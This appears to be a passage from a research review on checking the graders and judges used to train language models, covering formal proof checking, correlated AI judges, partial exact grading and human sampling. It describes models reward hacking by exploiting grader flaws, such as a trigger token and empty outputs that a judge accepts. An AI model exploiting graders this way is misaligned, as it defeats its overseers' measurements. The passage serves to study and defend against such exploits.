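Proof checkers such as Lean are more reliable within their limits. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the problem must first be translated into that statement, and a language model doing the translation can leave out the same case again. One system in the review translated answers to maths problems into formal statements and tried to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. This was accurate enough that training with the system gave almost the same average score across nine benchmarks as training with the true answers (35.4 and 35.6).

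Adding judges from other developers gives much less new information than adding the same number of independent judges would. Better weighting of their votes doesn't solve this, since Kohli found that reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real panels and independent ones. A judge from another family may still be worth having if it rejects a specific exploit that the first judge accepts, such as an empty output. Finding out requires testing both judges on that exploit, because their overall agreement doesn't show how each one handles it.

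Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact grader on only one training step in ten removed most of the damage from the errors that had caused plateaus. The "python" error needed it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the flaw would still be there if the exact grading stopped.

For tasks that no program can grade exactly, people are the most independent check available, but they can review only a small sample. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts, and neither found an error. If 6% of the verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. A sample taken before training would also miss any exploit that first appears during training.

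It is therefore better to choose the sample during training and concentrate on answers where a mistake would matter most, such as high-reward answers that have recently become common. A study that Gupta and Joshi cite gives some support for this targeting. Models trained on their own answers, with correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
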